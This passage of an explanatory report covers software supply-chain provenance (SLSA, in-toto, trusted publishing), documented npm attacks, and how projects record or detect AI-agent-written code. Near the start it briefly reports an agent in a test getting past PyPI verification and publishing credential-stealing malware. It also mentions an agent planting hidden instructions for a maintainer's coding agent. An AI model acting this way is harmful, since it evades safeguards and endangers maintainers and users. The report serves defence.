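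An account may also be controlled by an agent rather than a person. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, got around the email and phone verification, and published a package that stole credentials. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. An agent that can open accounts could presumably also get valid certificates in those accounts' names.

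### The parts of an in-toto attestation

A bare signature does not explain what the signer meant by it. In-toto, an open framework for documenting how software is made, provides a common format for saying so. An attestation in this format has four parts:

- The subject identifies the file by its name and hash.
- The statement type tells software how to read the content, for instance as provenance or as the result of a security scan.
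- The content is the claim itself, such as the repository and commit behind the file.
- The signature covers all of the above and shows who makes the claim.

npm's *Generating provenance statements* describes two attestations that a release on npm can have. One links the package to its source and build instructions. The registry adds the other, which records that an authorised user published the package.

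Users still have to decide which signers to trust for which claims, because a claim in the correct format can be false. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the specification behind npm's provenance format, requires users to accept only particular pairs of signer and build service. For example, GitHub may vouch for a build run on its own service, but not for one run on Google's.

### Trusted publishing on npm and PyPI

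The attacker who targeted Nx stole a permanent token and used it two days later. Trusted publishing is meant to make such tokens unnecessary. It became generally available on npm at the end of July 2025 (GitHub, 2025), less than four weeks before the theft.

A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a token that identifies the repository and the workflow. npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings and, if they match, allows that run to publish. npm then generates provenance automatically if both the repository and the package are public.

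PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023 and began accepting in-toto attestations in 2024. Its standard tool for uploading from GitHub attaches a short attestation whose certificate identifies the repository and workflow that published the file. Projects can also upload more detailed provenance in SLSA's format.

Neither registry requires provenance, and many packages have none. Sample output in npm's documentation shows a project with 1,267 packages that have registry signatures and 74 that have attestations, but it dates from when attestations were new and is not a survey. A large attack in 2026 is better evidence that the old tokens are still common. The security company Endor Labs verified 1,136 malicious versions across 384 npm packages. After the first wave, the attackers typically published with stolen tokens and without provenance.

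### The SLSA levels

SLSA is a framework for grading how well a project protects its releases. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, has one track for how a package is built and a new one for how its source changes (SLSA, 2025).

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Build L1 | Provenance exists and describes how the package was built |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance |
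| Build L3 | The service also keeps builds from influencing each other or reaching the signing key |
| Source L1 | The project keeps its code in a version control system such as Git |
| Source L2 | The hosting platform preserves the full history and records who changed what, when, and under which controls |
| Source L3 | The platform continuously enforces the project's own rules on protected branches |
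| Source L4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change on those branches |

SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. An approval from GitHub's Copilot would therefore not count at Source L4, even though it can satisfy a project's own review rule.

Under the two-person rule, a change passes if one trusted person uploads it and another reviews it, or if two trusted people review it. An agent-written change therefore needs two human reviewers if it comes from the agent's own account, but only one if a maintainer uploads it under their own name, even though the maintainer may not have read it.

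An organisation may also permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. The specification's examples include Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and code that no single person can influence. A coding agent would be a poor candidate even if its program met this definition, because anyone who can file a bug report may be able to influence what it writes. AISI's agent tried to do this with hidden instructions for a maintainer's coding agent.

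A SLSA level explicitly does not cover whether developers wrote secure code, and it offers no direct protection against a producer who wants to do harm. It also applies to only one package, so a library at Build L3 may depend on another with no provenance.

### The provenance of an imaginary release

Suppose the volunteer from the router example publishes the compression library on npm as "foldpack", version 3.2.1. The release contains the agent's faulty fix. Its provenance, in SLSA's current format, might look like this:

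| Field and value | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: foldpack 3.2.1, with its hash | The statement is about exactly this file | Whether the file is safe |
| Statement type: SLSA provenance, version 1 | How to read the other fields | Whether they are true |
| Build type: GitHub Actions workflow | What kind of process ran | What each step did |
| External parameters: repository foldpack/foldpack, main branch, release.yml | Where the source and build instructions came from | Whether users should trust that repository, and whether anyone tampered with the instructions |
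| Internal parameters: started by a push; numeric repository and owner IDs | What set off the build, and which repository it was even after a change of name | Who pushed, and whether they had a right to |
| Resolved dependencies: commit 9c41e7 | The exact state of the source | Who wrote it, and what else the build downloaded |
| Builder: GitHub-hosted machine | Which service ran the build and recorded it | Whether an attacker's code was running inside the build |
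| Run number, start and finish times | Where to look for the build's logs | Whether the run ended normally |
| Signature, certificate and log entry | A job with this identity signed the statement, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the job did what the maintainer intended |

Every entry in a release's SLSA provenance can be true even if the library lets an attacker into a router that uses it. SLSA has no standard field for the code's author or for whether an agent took part. An investigator can follow the commit to the pull request and find the account that opened it, but would then need help from the operator or a company with records of the account.

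The provenance could still protect the volunteer from a false accusation. If the router maker suspected that someone had swapped the package on the volunteer's laptop, the record would show that GitHub had built the package from the public commit. The flaw would then have to be in the source, in something the build downloaded, or in the build itself.

GitHub (2023) explains that when somebody views a package's provenance, npm checks for the linked repository and commit and displays an error if they no longer exist. The signed statement remains in Sigstore's log, but an investigator cannot read code that its owner has deleted or made private.

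The record also helps little if users don't know what to expect in it. SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted and requires users to verify them, for instance by checking that foldpack comes from foldpack/foldpack rather than a lookalike. Few people will do this by hand for hundreds of dependencies, and agents add to the number. The security company Bloom Security estimates that agents on a developer's machine install close to 350 packages a month, not counting dependencies (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

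### The controls against four incidents

The table covers what each control would have done in four of the incidents. Most entries are judgements, since only Nx was using provenance.

| Control | xz | Nx | Fedora's agent | AISI's pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commits and archives | No help: Jia Tan's signatures were genuine | No help: publishing with the stolen token required no commit | Weak evidence about who controlled the account | No help: an agent can sign with its own key |
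| Sigstore signature | Would have named an account, not a person | Its absence could have warned users | Would have named the disputed account | Would have named the agent's account |
| Trusted publishing and provenance | Would have exposed the altered archive or forced the trigger into the repository | Missing provenance exposed the releases but did not block them | No help: the maintainers published the patch themselves | Would have accurately recorded the malware's source, had anyone merged it |
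| Hardened build service (Build L3) | No help against a malicious maintainer | No help against the unsafe trigger or the token theft | No help | No help |
| Two human approvals (Source L4) | Collin would have had to approve the test files | The faulty workflow apparently had a proposer and an approver | A second maintainer might have refused | The false supporter's approval would not have counted |
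| Independent rebuild from source | Would probably have revealed the difference | Would have revealed the difference | No help: the patch was in the source | No help: the malware would have been in the source |

In the xz attack, the signature was good and the signer was legitimate, so a signature check would have given users a reason to trust the backdoored archives.

Provenance would have been more useful, because the script that triggered the backdoor was missing from the repository. If distributions had accepted only archives that a public workflow had built from a known commit, Jia Tan would have had to commit the script where anyone could read it. SLSA's designers make this argument about malicious producers in general and about event-stream, where they say provenance would have shown that the malicious dependency either did not match its source or did not come from a proper build.

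Jia Tan could still have met that requirement by merging a disguised build script into the repository, where the test files already contained the payload. The provenance would then have correctly named the commit that contained both. Two-party review would have involved Collin, but the files looked like ordinary test archives. SLSA requires platforms to display text changes in readable form but only recommends this for other files.

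The missing provenance at Nx was a useful clue only because genuine Nx releases normally had it. According to Strumpflohner, Nx and its editor extension now check provenance whenever they run the latest version, so a missing record has become a warning sign for these tools.

Trusted publishing would have prevented Nx's attacker from stealing a token and using it two days later, but it might not have stopped the attack. The attacker could start the project's real publishing workflow on a malicious branch. By default, npm's trusted publishing checks the repository and the workflow's filename, and both would have been correct. The attacker could probably have published during that run, with valid provenance that named the malicious branch. The human approval that Nx later added to its release process closes this route.

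Signatures could have added a little evidence in the Fedora case. If the agent's commits had been signed with a key that Nathan Giovannini had used for years, a thief would have needed more than his password. But a new key would have been consistent with all three of Adam Williamson's explanations, because either the owner or a thief could have registered it. For AISI's pull request, the decisive check was Sinan Can Demir's reading of the code, and no control in the table can substitute for that.

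### Malicious releases with valid provenance

When GitHub introduced provenance in 2023, it said that attackers seldom changed a project's source and more often used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version. Provenance can expose such an attack, as it did at Nx. In 2026, attackers also published through projects' own build systems, so their releases had genuine provenance.

The largest such case in the first half of the year involved TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes on 11 May. SLSA (2026) describes three steps. The attackers opened a pull request that ran code through `pull_request_target`, the trigger that Nx had used. That code planted malicious files in a cache of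 downloads that GitHub reuses to speed up later builds. When TanStack's release workflow loaded the cache, the attackers' code found the publishing token in the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

The resulting provenance named the correct repository, workflow and branch because the attack happened inside that workflow. In its September 2025 documentation, npm had promised that such tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", but this attack showed that they can be extracted.

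Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported at the time that the packages carried valid attestations at Build L3. SLSA's designers replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. The built-in provenance in npm reaches only Build L2, which does not require a platform to isolate builds from each other. The designers say a platform that met Build L3 would have prevented the poisoned cache.

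This is a fair defence of the specification, but it would not have helped TanStack's users, who saw the right project and a valid signature. Checking that the packages came from the expected builder would not have helped either, as the designers acknowledge. But both workflow runs that published malware ended in failure, because a test caught a problem after the code had stolen the token. Standard tools for verifying SLSA provenance do not check whether a run succeeded. The designers think an alert on releases from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

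Three weeks later, attackers used a Red Hat employee's stolen GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's npm packages. According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, the attackers avoided code review by pushing "orphan" commits, which have no link to a project's earlier history. They then started workflows that published the malware with valid SLSA provenance. In this case, a careful user could have detected the attack from the provenance, since it would have led to a commit outside the project's normal history.

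Another attack was smaller but better documented. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports findings from the security company CloudSEK. On 9 September, an intruder used the account of the maintainer of the npm package dforge-mcp for 105 minutes. The intruder changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start a release, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. The malicious version was the newest for about 35 minutes. Its attestation remains in Sigstore's public log and identifies the intruder's commit.

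CloudSEK concludes that provenance can show where a build took place but not whether the code that went into it was malicious. The company found that the attacker used a stolen key and did not exploit any flaw in GitHub or npm. Under trusted publishing, anyone who could push to that repository could publish the package. Source L4 would have made this attack harder because it requires approval from two people, which a single stolen account could not have supplied.

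Such records still help an investigator. The dforge-mcp attestation records the exact commit and build time, which lead to the account whose activity needs explaining. But that account belongs to the victim of the theft, as the Fedora account may have, so anyone who treats the attestation as proof of authorship would blame the wrong person.

### Names that changed hands

In October 2026, Zorz reported a flaw in trusted publishing that Bloom Security had found. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository's name. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could often register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish the package without stealing a credential. Bloom tested the full attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages, with over a million combined downloads a month.

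The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the flaw applied only if the repository had never published a version of the package to npm. After a first successful release, npm tied the package to the repository's permanent number. GitHub already included that number in its tokens, and the sample provenance it published in 2023 contained one, but npm didn't check the number when a maintainer had set up the connection and not yet used it.

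A package published this way would also have had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. The repository's name would have matched the maintainer's old documentation, although the owner had changed.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced that a new configuration now expires unless the project publishes successfully within 48 hours. GitHub did not say in its statement whether it had also secured older configurations, and nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw before then.

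The coding agents' own plugins had a similar weakness, which researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September under the name Plugin4Shell. A plugin adds functions to an agent, and marketplaces pin each one to a reviewed commit. According to Trent, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use the commit's hash as a branch name, and the agent would report a correct installation while running different code. Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically, so the attacker could replace a plugin that a developer had already installed.

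Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when the researchers published, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Verifying a hash is one of the simplest checks in this section, and all four companies had left it out. The omission can also obscure who wrote a change. If a replaced plugin had altered what an agent wrote, the developer might have signed the commit in good faith, and the signature would have contained no sign of the plugin.

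### What the designers changed

Npm has always cautioned that provenance does not guarantee a package is free of malicious code. It accurately describes provenance as a link to source code that developers can audit, but the people who most need protection will never do an audit.

SLSA's designers answer that provenance is evidence, and that users need a policy for deciding whether it is good enough. A policy could require a source attestation showing who reviewed the code, as well as build provenance showing where it was built. Since few organisations can check every dependency themselves, the designers suggest that a trusted verifier do so once and publish a signed summary. They also recommend independent rebuilders, who compile the same source on their own machines. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have reached those machines, but a rebuilder would still reproduce the agent's flaw in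 foldpack, because the flaw is in the source.

GitHub has responded by making attacks harder at several points. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) lists the changes GitHub made in the preceding months. According to InfoQ (2026), the two GitHub engineers see no single fix because attackers combine several weaknesses. Many of the changes alter default settings, which matters because an old default had left Nx vulnerable. Npm also now makes important accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code.

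Npm no longer accepts trusted-publishing tokens from workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` or issue comments. This change is sensible, but it alone would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the attacker took the token from the legitimate release workflow.

Staged publishing is a more substantial change. The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* describes how a project can send a finished package to a queue, where a maintainer must approve it with two-factor authentication before anyone can install it. GitHub calls this "proof of presence". GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that, since September, maintainers have also had to wait for a malware scan before approving a package.

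Staged publishing would probably have stopped the TanStack and dforge-mcp attackers if those projects had required it, because control of a workflow or a GitHub account would not have given them the maintainer's second factor. It also means a particular maintainer's account has approved each release, so users have someone to ask about it. But the maintainer may have little idea what is in the package. The malware in dforge-mcp, for example, was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. And Jia Tan, who was a maintainer, could have approved the xz releases personally.

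## Recording and detecting which code an agent wrote

A maintainer who approves a release vouches for the package, but the approval doesn't show what part an agent had in writing it. Projects need a separate record, which somebody has to make while the agent is working or soon afterwards. Four kinds of record exist or are on offer.

| Record | Who makes the claim | Who can check it | How it can be missing or false |
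|---|---|---|---|
| Commit label: a line in the commit message that names an agent | The agent's tool, or the person who commits | Anyone can read it, but only the operator and perhaps the provider have logs to compare it with | The person deletes it or types a false one |
| Line-level record: a list of the lines an agent wrote | The coding tool | As above, plus anyone who can open the linked conversation | Nobody installed the tool, or somebody edited the record |
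| Commit signed by a coding service | The company whose servers ran the agent | Anyone with the company's public key | The person copies the code into a commit of their own |
| Agent credential: a certificate that ties an agent to its operator | The organisation that issued it | Anyone who trusts that organisation | The agent uses an ordinary account, or somebody steals the credential |

### Labels in commit messages

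The usual label is a trailer, a line at the end of a commit message that consists of a name, a colon and a value. Claude Code adds one that begins `Co-authored-by: Claude` and ends with an Anthropic email address. Programmers used "Co-authored-by" to credit human colleagues before coding agents existed, so the trailer identifies an agent only if the name or address does. "Generated-by" suggests that a tool wrote the substance of the change, while "Assisted-by" suggests that a person wrote it with help. Git does not define these terms, so projects can use them differently.

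Labels are easy to add, remove, or fake. A developer can switch them off in a tool's settings or delete them before committing. A developer whose own patch broke something might add a false label to share the blame with Claude. Labels added in good faith can also end up on the wrong change. Wiz found that a squashed commit at Snowflake carried a co-author credit from an unrelated change.

### Line-level records

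A label applies to a whole commit, which may mix an agent's lines with a person's. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of the Cursor code editor, proposes a common format for recording authorship line by line. For each file, a trace record lists ranges of lines and classifies the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code.

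To find out who wrote line 50 of a file, an investigator would first run `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, then look up that commit's trace and find the range that includes line 50. Thoughtworks' technology guide entry *Agent Trace* (2026) notes that `git blame` alone can't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change. At Nx, a trace might have settled whether Claude Code wrote the line that printed the pull request's title. The linked conversation might have shown what the developer had asked for, which matters more for answerability.

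The format has gaps that would hinder an investigation. Its schema has no field for a signature, so anyone who can edit a record can change it unnoticed. It also has no field for the operator, so even an intact record identifies a model, not a person. Cursor leaves open where tools should store the records and what should happen to them when developers merge or rearrange commits. A record can include a hash of the lines so that tools can find them after they move, but the kind of hash used in the examples does not protect against deliberate tampering. In January 2026 the specification was at version 0.1.0 and still open for comments, and its sample records used a version number that its own schema would reject.

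An open-source tool called agentdiff connects to Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and other agents, and writes a signed record of the agent, the model, part of the prompt and the exact lines written. The signature protects the record against later changes. But if the signing key is on the developer's computer, the developer can still sign a false record or temporarily turn the tool off.

### Commits signed by a coding service

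When an agent runs on a company's servers instead of the developer's computer, the company can sign each commit with its own key, as GitHub signs the merges that people make on its website. Such a signature is the strongest record in common use, because a developer would have to steal the company's key to fake one. The company also knows which customer started the task, so a maintainer knows whom to ask, though the company might refuse to name the customer without a court order.

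The signature covers only work done on those servers and is lost if a maintainer squashes the pull request. A missing signature is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the code.

### Credentials for agents

A credential would identify the agent itself and could lead to whoever is responsible for it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the model of aircraft. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it. They think such identifiers are most justified where an AI system can have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people. An agent that emails maintainers and publishes posts about them would fit this description.

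*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) specifies at least a unique identifier for each agent instance. An issuer could add certifications or a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its risks. If an agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents, an identifier could connect their activities to the original agent. It would also let a platform act against one agent without blocking everything else that runs on the same model.

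For a library, an operator might prove their identity to an issuer, which would give the operator's agent a signed credential. The agent would present it with each pull request, and the project would check the issuer's signature without learning the operator's name. If the change did harm, the issuer would reveal the name to the maintainers or a court. This would have helped with crabby-rathbun, which was open about being an agent but had no known operator.

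Agent credentials would not have helped with Kai Gritun, because an agent that passes for a person has no reason to present one. A project could prevent this only by requiring people to prove their identity too. A valid credential also doesn't show who controlled the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that thieves could steal identifiers and that attackers could manipulate an agent into acting for them. The credential would then identify an operator who had, at worst, protected the agent poorly.

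Official standards are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, inviting comments on a possible demonstration project but setting no requirements. The paper mainly covered agents inside organisations, where an employer knows its staff and controls their accounts. The problem is harder for volunteer maintainers, who have to deal with agents sent by strangers.

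### A manifest for the whole project

Even with an accurate record of which code an agent wrote, a reviewer still has to decide what to do about it. In July 2026, *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* proposed an Agent Governance Manifest, a file in which a project sets out its rules for contributions made with agents. The manifest divides the code into risk zones and lists what evidence a change to each zone needs, what a person must confirm, and what should block the change. The contributor's agent reads the file and prepares the evidence. A person confirms it, and the maintainers then check it and decide on the change.

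In the router example, the code that limits how much the library writes into memory would presumably be in a high-risk zone. If the manifest required tests with hostile archives for any change there, the volunteer would have seen at once that they were missing.

The researchers examined 50 GitHub repositories. General rules for contributors were widespread, but no repository had a project-wide arrangement of this kind. In a controlled test, 15 people reviewed contributions with and without material based on the manifest. Reviewers identified the exact risk label in 37 of 38 cases with the material, compared with 15 of 37 without it. They rated the support they received at 6.14 on a seven-point scale with the material and 3.27 without it.

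These are large differences, but the test measured only whether reviewers could tell how the project's rules applied to a change. A reviewer can correctly label a change "high risk" and still miss the loosened check. In a separate trial, another 15 people used agents to prepare 45 evidence packages. All 45 represented the main points correctly, and 41 passed strict structural checks. That is encouraging for honest contributors, but an agent that can produce a tidy package for a good patch can probably produce one for a malicious patch.

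### A census of agents' traces

All of these records depend on somebody's cooperation. When code arrives without a record, researchers look for traces left by agents. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace, using snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They checked samples totalling 495 items by hand to see how often each detection method was right.

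| Trace | Example | Correct in the April 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | A commit from OpenHands' registered address | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated with Claude Code" | 90.5% |
| A suffix on the author's name | A developer's name followed by "(aider)" | 86.8% |
| A settings file in the project | CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Claude | 92.0% |

The figure for settings files measures only whether the files were genuine. Of the projects with a Claude settings file, 63.6% also had a commit that Claude visibly worked on. Some false matches had innocent causes, such as human authors named Claude.

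Each method found only part of the agents' activity. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for Claude Code's own account returned 28,154 commits. Also searching commit messages raised the total to 850,157, so a study that relied on the account alone would have missed about 29 of every 30 of these commits. The larger total is still a minimum because it excludes commits that left no trace, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

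Agents also differ in where they leave traces. OpenAI's Codex appeared in 814,522 pull requests in a separate collection, but Khosravani and Mockus could attribute only 843 commits to it. They think this is because projects squash its pull requests, which erases the agent's name from the permanent history. Claude Code appeared in few pull requests but a great many commits. In the oldest snapshot, 92,276 projects contained settings files for GitHub Copilot, yet fewer than 0.5% of commits showed a trace of it. Someone investigating a faulty line should therefore check the original pull request as well as the commit, and should not treat the lack of a trace in either as proof that a human wrote it.

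Visible traces also became more common in projects that used agents. Among projects with at least one marked commit between December 2025 and April 2026, the share of commits that were marked rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% by March, excluding conventional bots. The census can't separate the effect of greater agent use from that of any change in how many agents label their work.

### Recognising an agent by its writing

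An agent's style may still identify it when it leaves no label. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, trained a system on 33,580 pull requests from five agents and 6,618 from people. The system used each pull request's title, description, commit messages and added code, along with measures such as message length and how evenly the change was spread across files. Ghaleb first removed trailers, links and the agents' names so that the system could not rely on them.

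Agents had recognisable habits. Copilot opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", Codex wrote very short messages, and Claude Code wrote long ones with bullet points. The code was much less distinctive than the prose around it.

Ghaleb reports accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged pull requests that an agent really wrote. Recall is the share of agent-written pull requests that the system flags. The score is their harmonic mean:

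F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect system scores 1. A system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 scores about 0.85. Reversing the two figures would give the same score but more false accusations. In telling agents from humans, AgenTag scored 0.89 with all the evidence, 0.85 with only the pull request's text, and 0.65 with only the code, which is not far above guessing. The text-only version scored 0.81 on repositories it had not seen in training.

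These scores come from balanced samples, with as many agent-written pull requests as human ones, and few projects have that mix. Suppose a project receives 1,000 unlabelled pull requests and agents wrote 100 of them. If a system with a score of 0.85 is wrong about 15% of the time in each group, it will flag 85 of the agents' pull requests and 135 of the 900 that people wrote. People would therefore have written 61% of the 220 flagged pull requests. With a score of 0.89, the share would still be about 53%. If agents had written 400 of the 1,000, the share at 0.85 would fall to 21%, still far too high for a public accusation.

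The real error rate may be somewhat lower, because some of the pull requests labeled "human" in the data were not purely human, and correctly flagging those counted as an error. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI help in 5.0% of the "human" pull requests, and in 14 of the 40 that the system rated most agent-like.

Other problems make an accusation riskier than the score suggests. The system mostly recognises how somebody describes a change, so a programmer who writes the code by hand but asks a chatbot to tidy the description may be mistaken for an agent. Fedora's developers faced a similar difficulty with the emails sent in Nathan Giovannini's name. Testing more of the same person's work may not help, because someone flagged for a neat, bulleted style will be flagged again. The pull requests also date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they predate the agents that people use now.

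An operator who wants to hide an agent can tell it to write plainly, and Ghaleb points out that one line in a settings file might be enough. The people most likely to escape detection are therefore those who set out to deceive, while an honest contributor with a formulaic style doesn't know there is anything to avoid. A maintainer could reasonably use a detection system to decide whom to ask about a patch, but not to justify a ban, let alone a claim for damages.

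### From a published flaw back to a commit

Detection can also start from the harm. The Vibe Security Radar, a project of Georgia Tech's Systems Software and Security Lab (SSLab), looks for published security flaws that AI-written code introduced. ("Vibe coding" means letting an AI write software with little or no reading of the result.) According to the project's account of its method, it works backwards from each flaw:

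1. It collects security advisories from public databases and finds the commit that repaired each flaw.
2. It runs `git blame` on the code that the repair changed, to find the earlier commits that wrote it.
3. It checks those commits for signs of about 40 AI tools, such as co-author trailers and the email addresses of agents' accounts.
4. A language model studies the repair and judges whether the marked commit caused the flaw or merely touched the same file.

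According to the code's documentation, the radar splits squashed commits back into the original commits, which should catch mistakes like the one Wiz made over Snowflake. Tracing lines this way can still fail. The last commit to change a line may only have reformatted it, and if the flaw is a missing check, there may be no faulty line to trace.

The most recent count, on the radar's public page, is 78 flaws for the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, with 43 rated high or critical. The radar had scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace a repair for only 24% of them.

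News reports mostly cite an earlier total of 74, from 20 March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* divides this into about 18 cases in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, with 35 in March alone. Part of the rise is surely real, but it also reflects more use of agents that sign their work. The count dates each flaw by its publication, which can come long after an agent wrote the code.

The project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, regards these totals as a lower bound, because the radar can detect an AI tool only if the tool left a mark that nobody removed. Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, the software behind the crabby-rathbun agent, which has more than 300 security advisories and relied heavily on AI-written code. Its developers had removed most of the traces, so the radar could confirm only around 20 cases. Based on projects like this, Zhao estimated that the true number was five to ten times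 higher, or roughly 400 to 700 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*).

The direction of that estimate is convincing, but its size is a rough guess because OpenClaw is not a typical project. The phrase "strict lower bound" in the code's documentation is also slightly too strong, because the language model can identify the wrong commit, which would inflate the count. The researchers themselves warn of errors.

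Zhao also cautions against dividing 74 by the number of advisories. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that this would make AI-written code look far safer than human code, when the low number "reflects detection blind spots". The radar found no sign of AI in the remaining advisories, but many could still involve it.

The team hopes to recognise AI-written code without labels, from its variable names and error handling. AgenTag's poor results on code suggest this will be difficult, although its method used only the first 4,000 characters of each change and may have missed part of the signal.

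### Why the tools that label their work look worse

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 flaws in March 2026, and GitHub Copilot for four. Zhao attributes much of the difference to labelling. He told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's suggestions inside an editor leave no trace.

If two agents each cause 100 published flaws, but one labels 90% of its commits and the other 5%, the radar would find about 90 flaws from the first and five from the second. The first would look eighteen times as dangerous, although the two are equally dangerous. Its provider could improve its reputation by dropping the label, but this would make its code no safer and leave the maintainers of affected libraries with less information.

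Popularity also distorts the comparison, because an agent that writes more code will cause more flaws even if it is careful. A fairer measure would be the number of flaws per thousand labelled commits, for agents doing similar work. The census has a similar measure for reversals. In the same projects, developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's, but they reverted commits by OpenHands, another coding agent, more often than people's. However, developers revert a change when they notice a problem, and a security flaw like the one in the compression library can go unnoticed for months.

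## Project rules on agents and whether disclosure should be mandatory

Tools that label their work can look worse than tools that don't, so contributors and providers have a reason to leave labels off. Some projects respond by requiring disclosure. Others only recommend it or take no interest in it, and a few refuse AI-written code.

### The Linux kernel's argument over one line

The Linux kernel's rules go back to a patch that a maintainer accepted without knowing that a language model had written it. The patch was published in Linux 6.15 under the name of Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the kernel's stable releases and had reviewed and tested it. In June 2025 Levin told a conference that the model had written all of it, including the description. Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who had accepted the patch, said afterwards that if he had known, he would have read it more closely and found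 a small mistake in it.

It was clear who was responsible for the patch, because Levin, a well-known developer, had signed it off and could explain it. But Rostedt did not know that AI had written it, and knowing this might have changed how he reviewed it.

The next month a developer proposed a standard tag for such cases. In the thread, *Tool disclosure tag* (2025), some kernel developers preferred an ordinary sentence in the patch email, and one asked what automated system would ever use a tag. Levin then pushed for a written consensus at the kernel maintainers' yearly summit. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the outcome was that a human must be accountable for every patch, purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit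 to enforcing it.

Under the resulting document, released with Linux 7.0 in 2026, contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and, in the words of the Linux kernel documentation, the "specific model version used". Within months, kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed deleting the requirement. Koolstra (2026), in the mailing-list thread *remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, quotes his reasons: not everyone followed the rule, and the line gave AI companies free advertising. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that the project should get people to follow the rule. He didn't care which model contributors named and was happy for them to make one up, as long as he could tell that someone had used an LLM (a large language model, the kind of AI that coding agents run on).

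Christian Brauner, another maintainer, proposed a compromise that shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Corbet (2026) was nervous about applying it without a consensus. He also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before accepting them, so the permanent history did not label those patches even though their contributors had. By September, a copy of the kernel documentation contained the shorter line.

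In October 2026 the maintainers decided to drop the tag altogether. According to LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), "maintainers still want to know about how a patch was created", but they want that information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore goes too far in suggesting that contributors may now keep quiet about AI. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported the change as a decision, while Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) described it as a proposal. By early November the kernel documentation on AI assistants no longer had a section on attribution.

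A cover letter stays in the mailing list's public archive but is not part of the commit. LPAR complains that when terrible defects turn up, nobody will readily be able to tell whether an AI wrote the code. An investigator with one suspect commit can usually find the email behind it. Finding every AI-assisted commit in a release is much harder, because searching the project's history will no longer produce a list.

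The kernel project therefore gave up a searchable record of AI use but kept its rule that a human must sign off on each patch and take responsibility for it.

### Rules at six other projects

The table compares the kernel's current rules with those of LLVM (a toolkit for building compilers), matplotlib (a charting library), OpenInfra (the foundation behind the OpenStack cloud software), the Apache Software Foundation, and the Linux distributions Fedora and Gentoo.

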